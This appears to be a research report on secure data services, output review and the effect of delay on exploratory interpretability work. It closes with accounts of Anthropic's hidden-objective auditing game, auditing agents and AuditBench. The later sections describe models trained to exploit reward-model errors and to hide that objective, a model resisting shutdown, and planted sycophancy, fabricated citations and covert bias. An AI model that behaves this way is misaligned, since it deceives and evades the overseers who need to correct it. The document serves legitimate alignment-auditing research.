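Only people with access to the results server can see unreleased results. OpenSAFELY forbids them to share these results in any way, including by describing them aloud, letting someone look over their shoulder, copying a number onto paper or sharing a screen.

As in the American research data centres, a team can explore at full speed only if everyone who helps choose the next step has access. In the blood pressure study, a statistician with access might see that checks held steady in one region. A local doctor might know why, but if the doctor had no access, the statistician could not mention the finding to them until output checkers had released it.

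When a job fails, the explanation is in a log file that may contain data, and the colleague who wrote the code may not have access to it. OpenSAFELY releases error logs only in exceptional circumstances, after the researcher has deleted all unnecessary data. Otherwise it expects both colleagues to log in and read the file on the server.

Green and colleagues are more relaxed about screen sharing within a project team. Their main argument is that a viewer cannot search the data, so a breach would require the screen to stay on a single record with enough detail to identify a person. They also say that screen sharing makes researchers much more productive and reduces the number of release requests. Some services allow it, others ban it, and many have no clear policy.

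OpenSAFELY's users have no direct access to the records, which makes such a breach even less likely. But an unreviewed table can contain a count of one or two, and someone who knows the area might recognise a patient from it. So the ban protects patients, although letting members of the same project share a screen would probably add little risk.

After release, researchers may show their results in confidence to key collaborators before NHS England approves publication. This helps teams with outside advisers, but each release adds a review to k. An AI developer could avoid many of these reviews by vetting the advisers too. That would mean vetting more people, but the team could then discuss each result with them as soon as it appeared.

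### How much of the delay is waiting

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* reports that researchers made 447 release requests from July 2021 to October 2022. The monthly number rose from fewer than 10 to more than 40. The median request contained five files.

Across 84 projects, the median was two requests per project. The mean was higher, at 5.3, because about 40% of projects had made more than five. Many projects were still active, so their final totals were probably higher. The institute asks researchers to group their outputs but accepts that they may need to show intermediate results to collaborators or respond to journal reviewers.

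Checkers answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within the target of seven days. These figures measure the time to an answer, which may be a request for changes. A researcher who has to correct a table and resubmit it waits for at least one more answer.

Between August and October 2022, reviewers also logged how long they spent on 75 requests. About 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% took less than 30. The few requests that took 30 to 40 minutes accounted for just over 30% of the reviewers' time.

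Most of the delay must therefore have been waiting. Even if two checkers each spent half an hour on a request, their combined time would be about 7% of two 7.5-hour working days. The institute did not publish waiting and checking times for the same requests, so the exact share is uncertain. But the gap is so large that matched data would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

The total workload was also modest. At an hour per request, 40 requests a month would take 40 hours, about one week of one person's time. The institute had trained more than 40 people in output checking, some of them at other universities. A service like this would speed up its answers more by having someone free when a request arrives than by shortening each check.

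Faster review could save a lot of time where researchers cannot view results inside the secure environment. If two people had checked the result of each of ten Othello rounds immediately, one after the other and taking ten minutes each, the reviews would have added a little over three hours to Nanda's project. Five-day reviews would have added 50 working days. An AI developer might therefore keep a checker on call during intensive work, although it would have to pay for the checker's waiting time.

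OpenSAFELY now aims to respond within five working days, about the same as its old target of seven days if that included weekends. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe*, from February 2025, reports that checkers answered most requests in under seven days and that most checks took under 30 minutes. These newer figures are too vague to show whether the service has become faster or slower.

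Researchers could avoid some repeat reviews. Unrounded counts cause about 30% of rejections, and missing context, such as a wrong file path or an unclear column name, causes about 25%. About 20% come from small counts that the researcher didn't remove properly. Software could detect many of these mistakes before a person reviews the request.

OpenSAFELY's current target equals the review time assumed for the hypothetical 30-round project, but that project also assumed that each round takes a tenth of a day. Whether a round on OpenSAFELY could be that short depends on q, the time a job spends queueing and running. The institute's figures cover only output review. They leave out the time between submitting code and seeing the result, which is the delay that matters most for exploration with inside viewing.

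### Why unfamiliar results take longer

OpenSAFELY's checkers mostly see established kinds of statistics, which helps explain why they can finish so quickly. To explain why other results take longer, Alves and Ritchie's *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* uses a classification from factory management that sorts requests by how well an organisation can prepare for them.

Alves and Ritchie estimated the shares in the table below from experience. The last column is a guess at how an AI developer might classify its own outputs.

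| Type | Share of requests | Example from statistics | Possible example from interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 80–90% | A simple table with large counts | A probe's error rate |
| Repeater | 10–20% | A table with a small count that the researcher wants to keep | Text written by a steered model |
| Stranger | 1–2% | A statistic that the team has never seen | The direction that a probe found |
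| Alien | No estimate | Records about individual people | A file of raw activations |

A computer or a junior member of staff can check a runner against fixed rules. Someone who understands the data has to judge whether each repeater is safe. An expert has to assess a stranger and decide how to treat similar results in future. For example, after seeing its first heat map, a team might classify all heat maps as runners. An alien is something the service was never meant to release, so managers have to decide whether to allow it.

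A new service for AI models would have few guidelines, so most early requests would be unfamiliar to its checkers. That share should fall as the checkers gain experience. A surprising idea can also produce a familiar kind of output. Nanda's "mine or theirs" probe was a new idea, but its main result was an error rate, like that of the earlier black-and-white probe. Unfamiliarity would therefore slow researchers who invent a new method more than those who use an old method to ask a new question.

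Published averages can hide these delays. Green and colleagues describe a hypothetical service that clears 85% of outputs in one day and 10% in three. The remaining 5% take an indefinite time because they require new thinking or a second opinion. The guide recommends leaving that 5% out of the normal performance figures and messaging the researcher to explain the delay. This gives a fair picture of ordinary work, but most requests from a team developing new methods could fall into the slow group while the service still met its target.

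Unfamiliar cases, such as machine-learning models, can be hard to judge. A trained model may contain information about individuals in its training data. Green and colleagues say that specialists largely agree on which models are definitely safe or unsafe to release, but that most models fall in between. They advise researchers to talk to a specialist before settling on a model, but note that many data services don't have one.

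OpenSAFELY deals with this by restricting the methods researchers may run. It bars neural networks, clustering and principal component analysis (a common way to find the main patterns of variation in a set of numbers). The reasons include limited computing power, too few staff to check outputs, and unknown privacy risks. Researchers may not run these methods even if they never intend to release the results, unless they get exceptional permission for an internal step in the analysis.

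In this case, being able to view results inside the platform does not help the researcher, because concern about releasing certain results prevents the experiment from running. OpenSAFELY, NHS England and a governance board review requests for new methods every quarter, so a researcher who discovers mid-project that they need clustering could wait months for the policy to change. Interpretability researchers often use principal component analysis on activations, so a similar policy would rule out some of their basic tools. An AI developer could let researchers run such methods and decide separately which results they may release.

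Some data services also slow the work by reviewing whole papers instead of individual results. A paper gives the checker more context and should contain only the results that the researcher needs. But it also contains a lot of text that is irrelevant to confidentiality, and each revision may need a full recheck. Green and colleagues object that this approach assumes research is more linear than it usually is. Researchers present early results at meetings, get comments and change the analysis before they have a final paper.

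Reviewing individual results has its own drawback, since researchers tend to submit more of them. A team may send tables for a presentation, then revised tables, then a version for the paper. Green and colleagues still prefer reviewing individual results, and recommend training researchers and allowing screen sharing to limit the number of requests.

Green and colleagues noted that researchers may be tempted to stray outside an approved purpose when changing it is slow, and a wait like the heart team's ten-month amendment would strengthen that temptation. Their guide still recommends asking researchers to confirm on each request form that the results are within scope. Nobody needs to check the answer routinely, because the question alone may make some researchers stop and think.

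### Longer waits and complaints at other services

The Office for National Statistics has had more trouble keeping up with output requests. ONS (2022) told users of its Secure Research Service (SRS) that requests took five working days, and that the five days started again after a researcher replied to a query from staff. The service raised the wait to at least 10 working days in May 2023, and an SRS bulletin that November put the average closer to 15.

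The bulletin attributes this to high demand and preparations for a move to a new system. Green and colleagues suggest another possible reason: work tends to fill the time allowed for it. They warn that a longer target makes a backlog look acceptable and weakens the case for more staff. The ONS figures are consistent with both explanations.

It is hard to tell whether the move to a single level of clearance in June 2024 shortened the wait, because ONS publishes quarterly figures on how long applications and data preparation take, but not on output review. The ONS service is much larger than OpenSAFELY was in 2022, with 868 current projects in July 2026, according to ONS, compared with just over 150. OpenSAFELY's faster answers may reflect its smaller size or narrower range of methods as much as better organisation.

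Researchers have complained about output review elsewhere too. *Processes*, a progress report from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, says some researchers found checks slower than before. Some also had to submit full reports when the service had previously accepted just the relevant sections. Users of one secure environment reported much longer waits for data and outputs, without a clear explanation. The regulator suggests that services publish how long each stage takes, including output checking.

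*Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) summarises a survey of researchers who use these environments. Once they had access, they found the procedures for importing material and exporting results the most unclear and bureaucratic part of the work. But they did not object to every control, and more than 80% found the training valuable. The summary supports the complaints, but it doesn't include the number of respondents or how long they waited.

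Respondents were also increasingly frustrated by the lack of computing power. This could be a bigger obstacle for interpretability, since running a large AI model takes far more of it than most statistical work. If researchers have to wait for a free machine, q grows, and they face that delay in every round.

### Automatic and semi-automatic checks

Some services have fully automated routine checks. Statistics Norway's microdata.no allows only outputs for which it has a fixed rule, and software makes every decision. The rules are strict, with an initial minimum of 1,000 observations for a table. Alves and Ritchie report that users still responded very positively, because they see each decision in real time.

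LISSY, a remote system for studying income and wealth data from many countries, combines software with human review. Users submit code without seeing the records and learn immediately whether it will run. The system sends some requests to a person for review, but encourages users to rewrite their code instead of waiting. LISSY handled 73,000 jobs in 2018, or about 200 a day, with a small staff. Alves and Ritchie don't say how long users waited for results or for human review, so LISSY shows that a queued system can handle many jobs, but not how quickly a researcher could complete a round.

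British services are trying a less complete form of automation. In the design that Green and colleagues describe, software checks each statistic as the researcher produces it. It can accept or reject the result, hide small counts, or pass on the researcher's request for an exception. Simple results would then need one human checker instead of two. When the guide appeared in October 2024, no service was using these tools in its regular work.

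ONS has since tested such a tool in its Secure Research Service. *SOAR*, a page from DARE UK, a British programme for secure research environments, describes the 14-month project, which had £46,760 of funding. The project examined whether researchers could use the tool remotely and how well it found risks compared with human checkers. The page gives no error rates or time savings, so it does not show that the tool would shorten the wait. DARE UK also surveyed 63 organisations in 2025 and still listed automation among the areas that needed further work.

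OpenSAFELY's figures suggest that automation would help most if software could release simple results without waiting for a person. Researchers would hardly notice if it only cut a ten-minute check to five minutes. For AI models, software could check a file's type and size, or confirm that it contains only error rates. It would be much worse at judging whether a probe's direction could help someone get around a safeguard, so an expert would still need to review those results.

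### Whether these limits make researchers plan better

One argument for such limits is that they force researchers to plan. Someone who can run any analysis instantly may try dozens and report only the most striking result. If each attempt takes effort, the researcher has a reason to choose carefully and write down the method beforehand.

OpenSAFELY encourages planning in several ways. Researchers write their code before they see real results, and the standard wording for papers refers to a protocol written in advance, with every version archived. They must also publish their code within 12 months of running it on patient data. But a researcher who can view results inside the system can still change the analysis and run it again as often as the queue allows. Any benefit probably comes more from the public record of the code than from the wait for results, and an AI developer could keep a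 similar record while giving researchers instant results.

The median of two release requests per project is also ambiguous. Researchers may have planned well, or they may have tried many analyses within OpenSAFELY and released only the last. OpenSAFELY asks researchers to finish their analyses before requesting release, to save checkers' time and avoid problems with small differences between tables. It does not claim that fewer requests make the findings more reliable.

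Some researchers told the Office for Statistics Regulation that detailed analysis plans were hard to write before they had explored the data. The UK Statistics Authority replied that it needs the plans to judge whether a project could serve the public interest. That is a reason to ask for a plan, but researchers who have to plan before exploring the data may write something vague or commit to a method that turns out not to suit it.

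Extra checks might even make researchers less careful. Green and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some researchers feel less need to check the quality of their results when a data service does so. This evidence is weak and concerns quality checks, not queues or limits on release, but it is a reason not to assume that more control leads to better research.

None of these sources compares the reliability of findings with and without such limits, so the claim that delay improves rigour is plausible but lacks direct evidence. A proper test would give similar teams the same question under different rules and then check which findings held up on new data.

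A custodian can ask for a plan without slowing exploration. Nanda needed freedom to find the "mine or theirs" probe, but by the time he flipped pieces on the board to test it, he knew what he expected to see, so he could have written down in advance which positions he would use and what would count as failure. This would have taken minutes and strengthened the part he considered weakest.

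## How interpretability researchers work, and experiments on working with delay

For much of his Othello project, Nanda had no hypothesis to test, but he had one by the time he flipped pieces on the board. He has now supervised more than 20 papers, and he advises new researchers to think of a project as four stages.

| Stage | Aim | Typical actions | Speed of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an idea | Choose a problem worth studying | Read key papers, ask a mentor, extend an earlier result | Slow, since a poor choice may only show late in the project |
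| Exploration | Gain information | Run many small experiments, plot the results in different ways, follow up oddities | Minutes, if the experiments are short |
| Understanding | Find out whether a specific hypothesis is true | Design tests that separate rival explanations, compare with simple methods, look for bugs | Fairly fast once a test is ready |
| Writing up | Reduce the findings to a few claims that would convince a sceptic | Draft, look for holes, run missing experiments | Slow, since it comes from readers |

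During exploration, researchers often don't know which question to ask. Nanda suggests that beginners aim for a new plot every few minutes and try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. In his experience, working out what is going on and what the plan should be often takes more than half of a project. He thinks new researchers get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis. Asking for a hypothesis on an application form could encourage the same mistake.

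Understanding begins when the researcher can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count against it. One of Nanda's example hypotheses is that a chat model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn. Researchers still go back to exploring when a result makes no sense or the hypothesis proves badly framed.

### Time limits and proxy tasks

Fast feedback is useful only if it measures the right thing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that may be easier for people to interpret. The team kept improving a score for how accurately these tools reconstructed the activations, but could not tell what a better score meant. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic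 Interpretability*, Nanda admits that he learned little in the first half of 2024.

The team learned more when it tried to do something specific with the tools. The tools were good at finding features nobody expected, but simple probes and steering worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

The team now checks its work with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for longer-term goals. For example, researchers who want to find hidden goals in future models can practise on a model that colleagues have deliberately given a hidden goal.

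An exploratory project can start without a proxy task. The researchers choose a setting where they expect to see something interesting and follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. Every few days they ask whether they have found anything. At the end they look for a proxy task that would confirm their ideas, and drop the project if they cannot find one. The team allows one extension, also with a time limit.

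Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin's project on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, shows how this works. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from, using text that the reasoning model had written. At each token they measured how far the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p·log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to a possible next token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the predictions match.

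Large differences were rare, and many came at the start of sentences in which the model backtracked, often beginning with "Wait". The researchers let the base model continue from "Wait" and found that it could backtrack reasonably well. This suggested that the base model already had the skill but did not use it at the right times. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model occasionally triggered backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

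The hybrid was the proxy task, and the researchers thought of it only after seeing the earlier results. The team calls its account stylised, so the real project was probably less tidy.

Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic explores more freely. One project started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chat model plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found an interesting direction in the activations using principal component analysis, which OpenSAFELY bars. Lindsey thinks objective tasks are useful as a final check but not much help before that.

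Google DeepMind attributes the group's success partly to good judgement and partly to being among the first to look inside new Anthropic models, which makes the group likely to find something. Outsiders who had to wait half a year for approval would lose much of that advantage.

All of this is practitioners' testimony. Nanda warns that his advice reflects his own experience and may not suit others, and the Google DeepMind account comes from his own team, so it is not independent support. Nobody timed the stages or compared teams with fast and slow feedback. But in both the evaluation-awareness work by Heidari's team and *Stories in Space*, researchers also chose later experiments because of earlier results. The description of how researchers choose their next step is therefore better supported than any claim about how much delay would hinder their work.

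### Which stages can wait

While a custodian reviews their application, researchers can look for ideas by reading or by trying small experiments on open-weight models. They may also be able to start studying the closed model through ordinary access. When Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, it read the model's written reasoning and then changed the prompt. The model always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown came before its other task. The team didn't need the model's activations, so outsiders could do similar work without a secure environment if the developer let them read the reasoning.

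Delay slows exploration most because each step depends on the last result. A fixed test of a stated hypothesis is much better suited to a queue because the researcher waits only once. Suppose a researcher believes that one direction in a model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests. A single job could remove that direction, remove several random directions for comparison, and record how often the model refuses in each case. If the result is confusing, though, the researcher has to explore again and wait for each new step.

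Researchers can write up their results during output review, but they still need access to the model. Nanda recommends starting a draft about a month before a conference deadline because writing often reveals missing experiments. If the project's approval had expired by then, running even one of these experiments could require an amendment.

### An extra half-second when exploring data

The controlled evidence on delay comes from other kinds of work. In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Liu and Heer studied 16 people with data analysis experience as they explored large datasets through linked charts. When a participant highlighted a bar in one chart, the other charts changed to show the matching data.

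Each participant spent up to 30 minutes on each of two datasets, 4.5 million check-ins from a location-sharing app and 140 million records of US flights. For one dataset, the researchers added a half-second delay to each highlight, selection, pan or zoom, without telling the participants. They had first tried a full second, but pilot participants found the system unusable. Half the participants had the delay in their first session and half in their second.

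Participants said aloud what they noticed. Liu and Heer divided the transcripts into separate statements and sorted these into categories, including observations, generalisations and hypotheses. They then analysed the number per minute with a model that had roughly this form:

rate = β₀ + β₁·delay + β₂·order + person + dataset + ε

β₁ is the effect of the delay, and β₂ is the effect of doing a session second instead of first. The person and dataset terms allow for talkative participants and for data that give people more to talk about. ε is the unexplained remainder.

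With the delay, participants moved the mouse less and looked at less of the data. They also made fewer observations, generalisations and hypotheses per minute, although they worked for about as long. The drop was mainly in findings that required several charts, and the researchers found no significant effect on findings from a single chart.

The effect could also outlast the delay. Participants who had the slow system first made observations and generalisations at a lower rate in their second session, when the system was fast. Yet 15 of the 16 participants thought the delay had not influenced them, and six did not report any difference in speed. People may therefore be poor judges of how delay affects their work, which is a reason for caution about interpretability researchers' accounts too.

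Liu and Heer counted findings but did not check their accuracy or score their quality. Users who waited longer might have made fewer but better observations. The study did not measure whether they planned more while they waited. The first author did most of the sorting.

Part of the effect may also be specific to moving charts. Without the delay, highlighting took about 20 milliseconds, fast enough for a series of updates to look like continuous motion. With the extra half-second, it no longer did. Interpretability researchers who wait minutes for a job don't see continuous motion to begin with, so this part of the effect would not apply to them.

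Evidence from longer delays is mixed. Another team repeated the design with delays of 6 and 12 seconds and again found harm, but no consistent difference between the two delays. People did as well with charts that filled in gradually as with instant ones, so a queued service might help researchers by showing partial results. In a thesis on systems for exploring data, Battle (2017) found that longer delays did more harm to people's analysis strategies, and that the harm was greater for people who already knew the subject. These results can't be reliably extrapolated to delays of days.

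The effect also depends on how much of the work is thinking. In the strategy game *Warcraft III*, according to a study that Liu and Heer cite, delays of up to several seconds made no significant difference to how well people played. Liu and Heer's explanation is that understanding the game and forming a strategy take much longer than that. If a round of interpretability takes 45 minutes of work, a few extra seconds would probably matter little too, but a day's wait could matter because it is much longer than the work itself.

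### Programmers who waited two hours

In the 1960s, computing centres had to choose between time-sharing and batch processing. Time-sharing let programmers work with the computer interactively. With batch processing, they handed in a job and came back for the result, much as researchers do with a queued job.

*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966; published in a journal in 1968) reports two experiments on debugging. In one, 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to solve equations that a user typed in and one to find the way through a maze. Each programmer debugged one program interactively. For the other, they gave staff written instructions for each run and waited two hours for the result.

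In the other experiment, nine trainees wrote a program to sort numbers and another to solve a puzzle with four cubes. In the non-interactive condition, they had to log out after every attempt to run the program. If others were waiting, they then queued for a terminal, usually for minutes.

The table shows the averages.

| Group and program | Debugging hours, interactive | Debugging hours, non-interactive | Computer seconds, interactive | Computer seconds, non-interactive |
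|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, equations | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1,266 | 907 |
| Experienced, maze | 4.0 | 12.3 | 229 | 191 |
| Trainees, sorting | 0.71 | 4.7 | 11.1 | 109.1 |
| Trainees, cubes | 9.2 | 13.6 | 290.2 | 875.3 |

Both groups finished sooner when they worked interactively. But the hours for the experienced programmers include the time they spent waiting. The gap is 8.3 hours for the maze program, or about four waits, and 15.7 hours for the equations, or about eight. If programmers needed that many runs, waiting alone would explain the gap, without any loss of concentration or skill.

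The trainees gained more from interactive work than the waiting time could explain. Sackman and colleagues suggest that programmers with constant access don't have to warm up and recall the problem before each run. That advantage would matter even more if the alternative were a wait of several days. However, the trainees in the non-interactive condition also had to log out after each run, so waiting was not the only interruption.

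The samples were small, and individual differences were very large. On the equations, the fastest programmer took 6 hours to debug and the slowest took 170, counting both conditions. For the experienced group, the difference in hours became statistically significant at the 2.5% level only after the researchers transformed the data and adjusted for coding skill. For the trainees, it reached only the 13% level. The researchers also used a simulated batch system, which ran on a time-sharing computer.

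In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, Lampson complained that an earlier report on this work did not consider what its numbers meant. The debugging hours included waiting time, which is a good reason to take his complaint seriously.

### Whether waiting makes people plan

Critics of time-sharing thought that constant access made programmers lazy and careless. The argument that OpenSAFELY's limits encourage planning rests on the same worry.

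Sackman and colleagues' results are ambiguous on this point. When they had to wait, the experienced programmers used 28% less computer time on the equations and 17% less on the maze, as one would expect if they planned more carefully, but the difference was not statistically significant. By contrast, the trainees used about ten times as much computer time on the sorting program in the non-interactive condition, and three times as much on the cubes.

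The best evidence for the argument is *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971). Twenty people of varying experience used a computer to solve a planning problem. After each set of results, the system locked 12 of them out for a time. Those who had to wait five minutes did better work than people with free access, spent less time and used less computer time.

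However, an eight-minute lockout, only three minutes longer than one that helped, was disruptive, especially for experienced users. The 12 people were split between the lockout lengths, so each group was small and the exact length at which a lockout starts to do harm is uncertain. Still, the experiment gives no support for a five-day wait.

Experiments with puzzles help explain why a pause can be useful. In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) tested whether people plan more when each move takes more effort or time. In work that Liu and Heer summarise, people slid numbered tiles into order. When they had to type a command instead of pressing a key, they planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. When the system locked them out for four seconds after each move, they moved the tiles less and worked out more of the solution in their heads.

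This works because a player can picture exactly what the board will look like after a move. Interpretability researchers run experiments because they don't know how the model will respond. Planning can help them weed out badly designed experiments, but they still have to run the rest to get the results. After seeing that the black-and-white probe worked badly, Nanda could have thought for a week and still not known which positions made one neuron active.

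Researchers can also choose to pause. Seven and colleagues found signs that self-imposed restraint improved efficiency too. Nanda similarly says it can help to set a five-minute timer before starting work, list possible next steps and pick the best.

### From seconds and hours to days and weeks

The delays in these experiments ranged from half a second to two hours, whereas waits in secure environments often last days or weeks. If each round took 45 minutes of work, a two-week exploration would allow about 27 rounds even with a two-hour delay, but only one if every result needed a five-day review.

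A long wait may also affect people differently, because users can keep thinking about the problem during a five-minute lockout, while most researchers would turn to other work over five days. They would get something else done, but would then have to remember what they had been doing and why. None of these experiments measured that trade-off.

The tasks also differ. Programmers corrected code that had to pass a known test, and puzzle players knew what the finished board looked like. Exploring data is more like interpretability because nobody sets the goal in advance. But Liu and Heer's participants had half an hour per dataset and didn't have to show that their findings were right.

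Google DeepMind reports that AI agents can now carry out some interpretability investigations. Experiments on human attention are weak evidence of how delay would affect agents. But if agents do the work in each round faster than people do, waiting will take up a larger share of the total time.

No published experiment appears to have varied how long interpretability researchers wait for results and measured what they find. Experimenters could randomly assign researchers to wait a minute, a day or a week for each result, and give everyone the same number of working hours. If the researchers studied a model with a deliberately hidden goal, like the one in a three-day audit at Anthropic, the experimenters would know the correct answer. They could record how many people found the goal, how many experiments they ran, and how long they took, both including and excluding the waiting.

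## An auditing game: finding a hidden objective in three days

An audit of an AI model investigates whether the model has undesirable behaviour or goals. Auditors of a real model have no answer key, so nobody can tell how much they missed. An auditing game has one, because some researchers train a model with a deliberate fault and others, who don't know what the fault is, try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held such a game in 2025 with four teams, and three found the fault.

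The teams knew only that something was wrong with the model, so they had to explore. Nobody varied how quickly the teams saw their results, so the game is an example of exploratory research but can't be used to compare fast and slow feedback.

### How the researchers made the model

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers by imitating human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes 52 such mistakes that the researchers invented. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when the dish is an omelette.

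The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on AI-written documents that described all 52 mistakes as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and kept the other five for testing. The finished model also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. Since nothing else connected these behaviours, the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models.

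At first the model stated this objective freely when asked. This would have ended the audit quickly, so the researchers also trained it never to reveal the reasons for its behaviour.

### What the teams had to find

The four teams had different levels of access to the model and to a sample of its training data, and one team got no training data. The teams reportedly had three days, although Anthropic's summary of the game gives neither a time limit nor the size of each team.

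After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours. The team then had to explain what caused it and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A winning answer had to identify errors in reward models as the cause and include the full list, so noticing one oddity, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, was not enough.

The teams started by talking to the model normally and got many odd answers. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also tried prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. When those words imitated a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes went on to mention reward models. Some teams also used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's activations.

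### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading a model neuron by neuron can be misleading. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of more readable features. In a common version, the strengths of the features are

f = ReLU(W·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

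ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Each feature i has a strength fᵢ, which changes with the input, and a direction dᵢ, which stays the same. c is a constant. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is large when the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The second, weighted by λ, is large when many features are active at once. The result is a big dictionary of features, only a few of which are active for any one token.

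The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers label a feature by looking up the texts in which it is strongest, much as Nanda did with his Othello neuron. They can check the label by steering, since subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations switches the feature off.

Autoencoders can reveal features nobody expected, so they suit an audit in which nobody knows what is wrong. But someone must first train the autoencoder on a large number of activations. Outside researchers studying a closed model would need the developer to supply an autoencoder or let them train their own.

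### The 90-minute investigation

On the most successful team, a single researcher found the decisive evidence after 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", searched through the features that became active, and found one that activated most strongly on texts about errors in reward models.

Those texts came from the model's training data and led to the small set of documents from which the model had learned about the 52 mistakes. Finding these documents was the breakthrough for all three successful teams. They could then read the list of mistakes in the documents or ask the model for everything it had learned about the subject.

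Anthropic doesn't name the features that the researcher looked at and rejected, so the false leads are missing from this account. The surviving steps still allow a minimum count of the rounds:

1. Run a prompt and see which features are active.
2. Open the strongest examples of a promising feature and recognise what they have in common.
3. Go to the documents, or back to the model, and extract the full list.

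Each of these depended on the result before it, so there were at least three rounds. There were almost certainly more, because the search covered many features and probably several prompts.

With a five-day output review after each result, three rounds would have meant 15 working days of waiting, and the first review alone would have lasted longer than the three-day game. Batching would have helped a little, because one job could list the active features with their strongest examples and so merge the first two rounds. But that output would consist largely of training text, which a developer may be less willing to release than almost anything else. Inside viewing would have let the researchers read that text without the developer having to release it.

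Anthropic was at first astonished by how well this approach worked, because it seemed to extract something the model had learned to conceal. The researchers then noticed a simpler explanation, which was that the prompt and the documents were both about AI models with worrying behaviour. Given the same prompt, a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, found the documents equally well without looking inside the model.

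They then tried a harder starting point, in which an auditor has only an omelette recipe with chocolate in it and wants to know why. A search of the training data for similar text returned other recipes. Many of the autoencoder features active while the model wrote the recipe were about cooking, but some were about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those on and off and found that they were responsible for the chocolate. This is better evidence for the autoencoder than the 90-minute result, because the text search failed and the researchers confirmed the cause by intervening. It also took at least one more round, because they had to see the list of active features before choosing which to switch off.

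### What the game says about access and speed

Only the team without access to the training data failed. That fits how the other teams worked, since the training documents contained the answer. But it was only one team, and its members may have differed from the others in skill or luck. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, and notes that a real model's faults may not trace back to a small set of documents.

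The game therefore gives some evidence about how much access to data matters, but hardly any about access to activations, because a text search would have found the same documents. It gives no direct evidence about speed, since a slow team with full access might have won given enough weeks.

In practice, though, access and speed are hard to separate. The features pointed to the training data, which the winning teams already had permission to use. Under a purpose-bound approval that covered only the model, a researcher with the same clue would have needed an amendment to add the dataset. If the amendment took 50 working days, the median for an ONS application, the researcher would have spent the whole three-day audit without the data, as the losing team did.

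Other methods could run into the same problem. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI traced bad behaviour by comparing a model before and after a harmful round of training. The researchers first picked the features whose activity differed most between the two versions. An outsider approved to study only the released model could not take that step.

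Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the game's model and its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. This release would make it easier to run an experiment with different waiting times. Recruiting would be the hard part, because there are few expert auditors and a person who has heard the answer can't play again.

### AI agents in the same game

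AI agents can repeat the game as often as the researchers like, because each run starts without memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on three auditing agents. One of them, the investigator, played the same game as the human teams. It could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a 13% success rate for the investigator agent under realistic conditions. The agent's main weakness was sticking to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

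Some of that gain would come from repetition alone. If each run succeeds with probability 0.13 and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − 0.87ⁿ

That is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. Anthropic does not say in its summary how many runs it combined. If it combined ten or more, at least one investigator probably had the right answer in many of the cases where the combined answer was wrong. Part of the difficulty would then be recognising a correct explanation among several wrong ones.

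The investigator agent relied on the same tools as the human teams. According to Anthropic, interpretability and semantic search were key to winning. Anthropic also cautions that the researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the result may overstate the agent's ability, and that the agent had trouble keeping track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not.

The other two agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its test could tell models with the behaviour from those without it. The second held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that the researchers had planted, but it produced many transcripts that a person had to read.

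### AuditBench

One model with one hidden objective provides little evidence of how well a tool works. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

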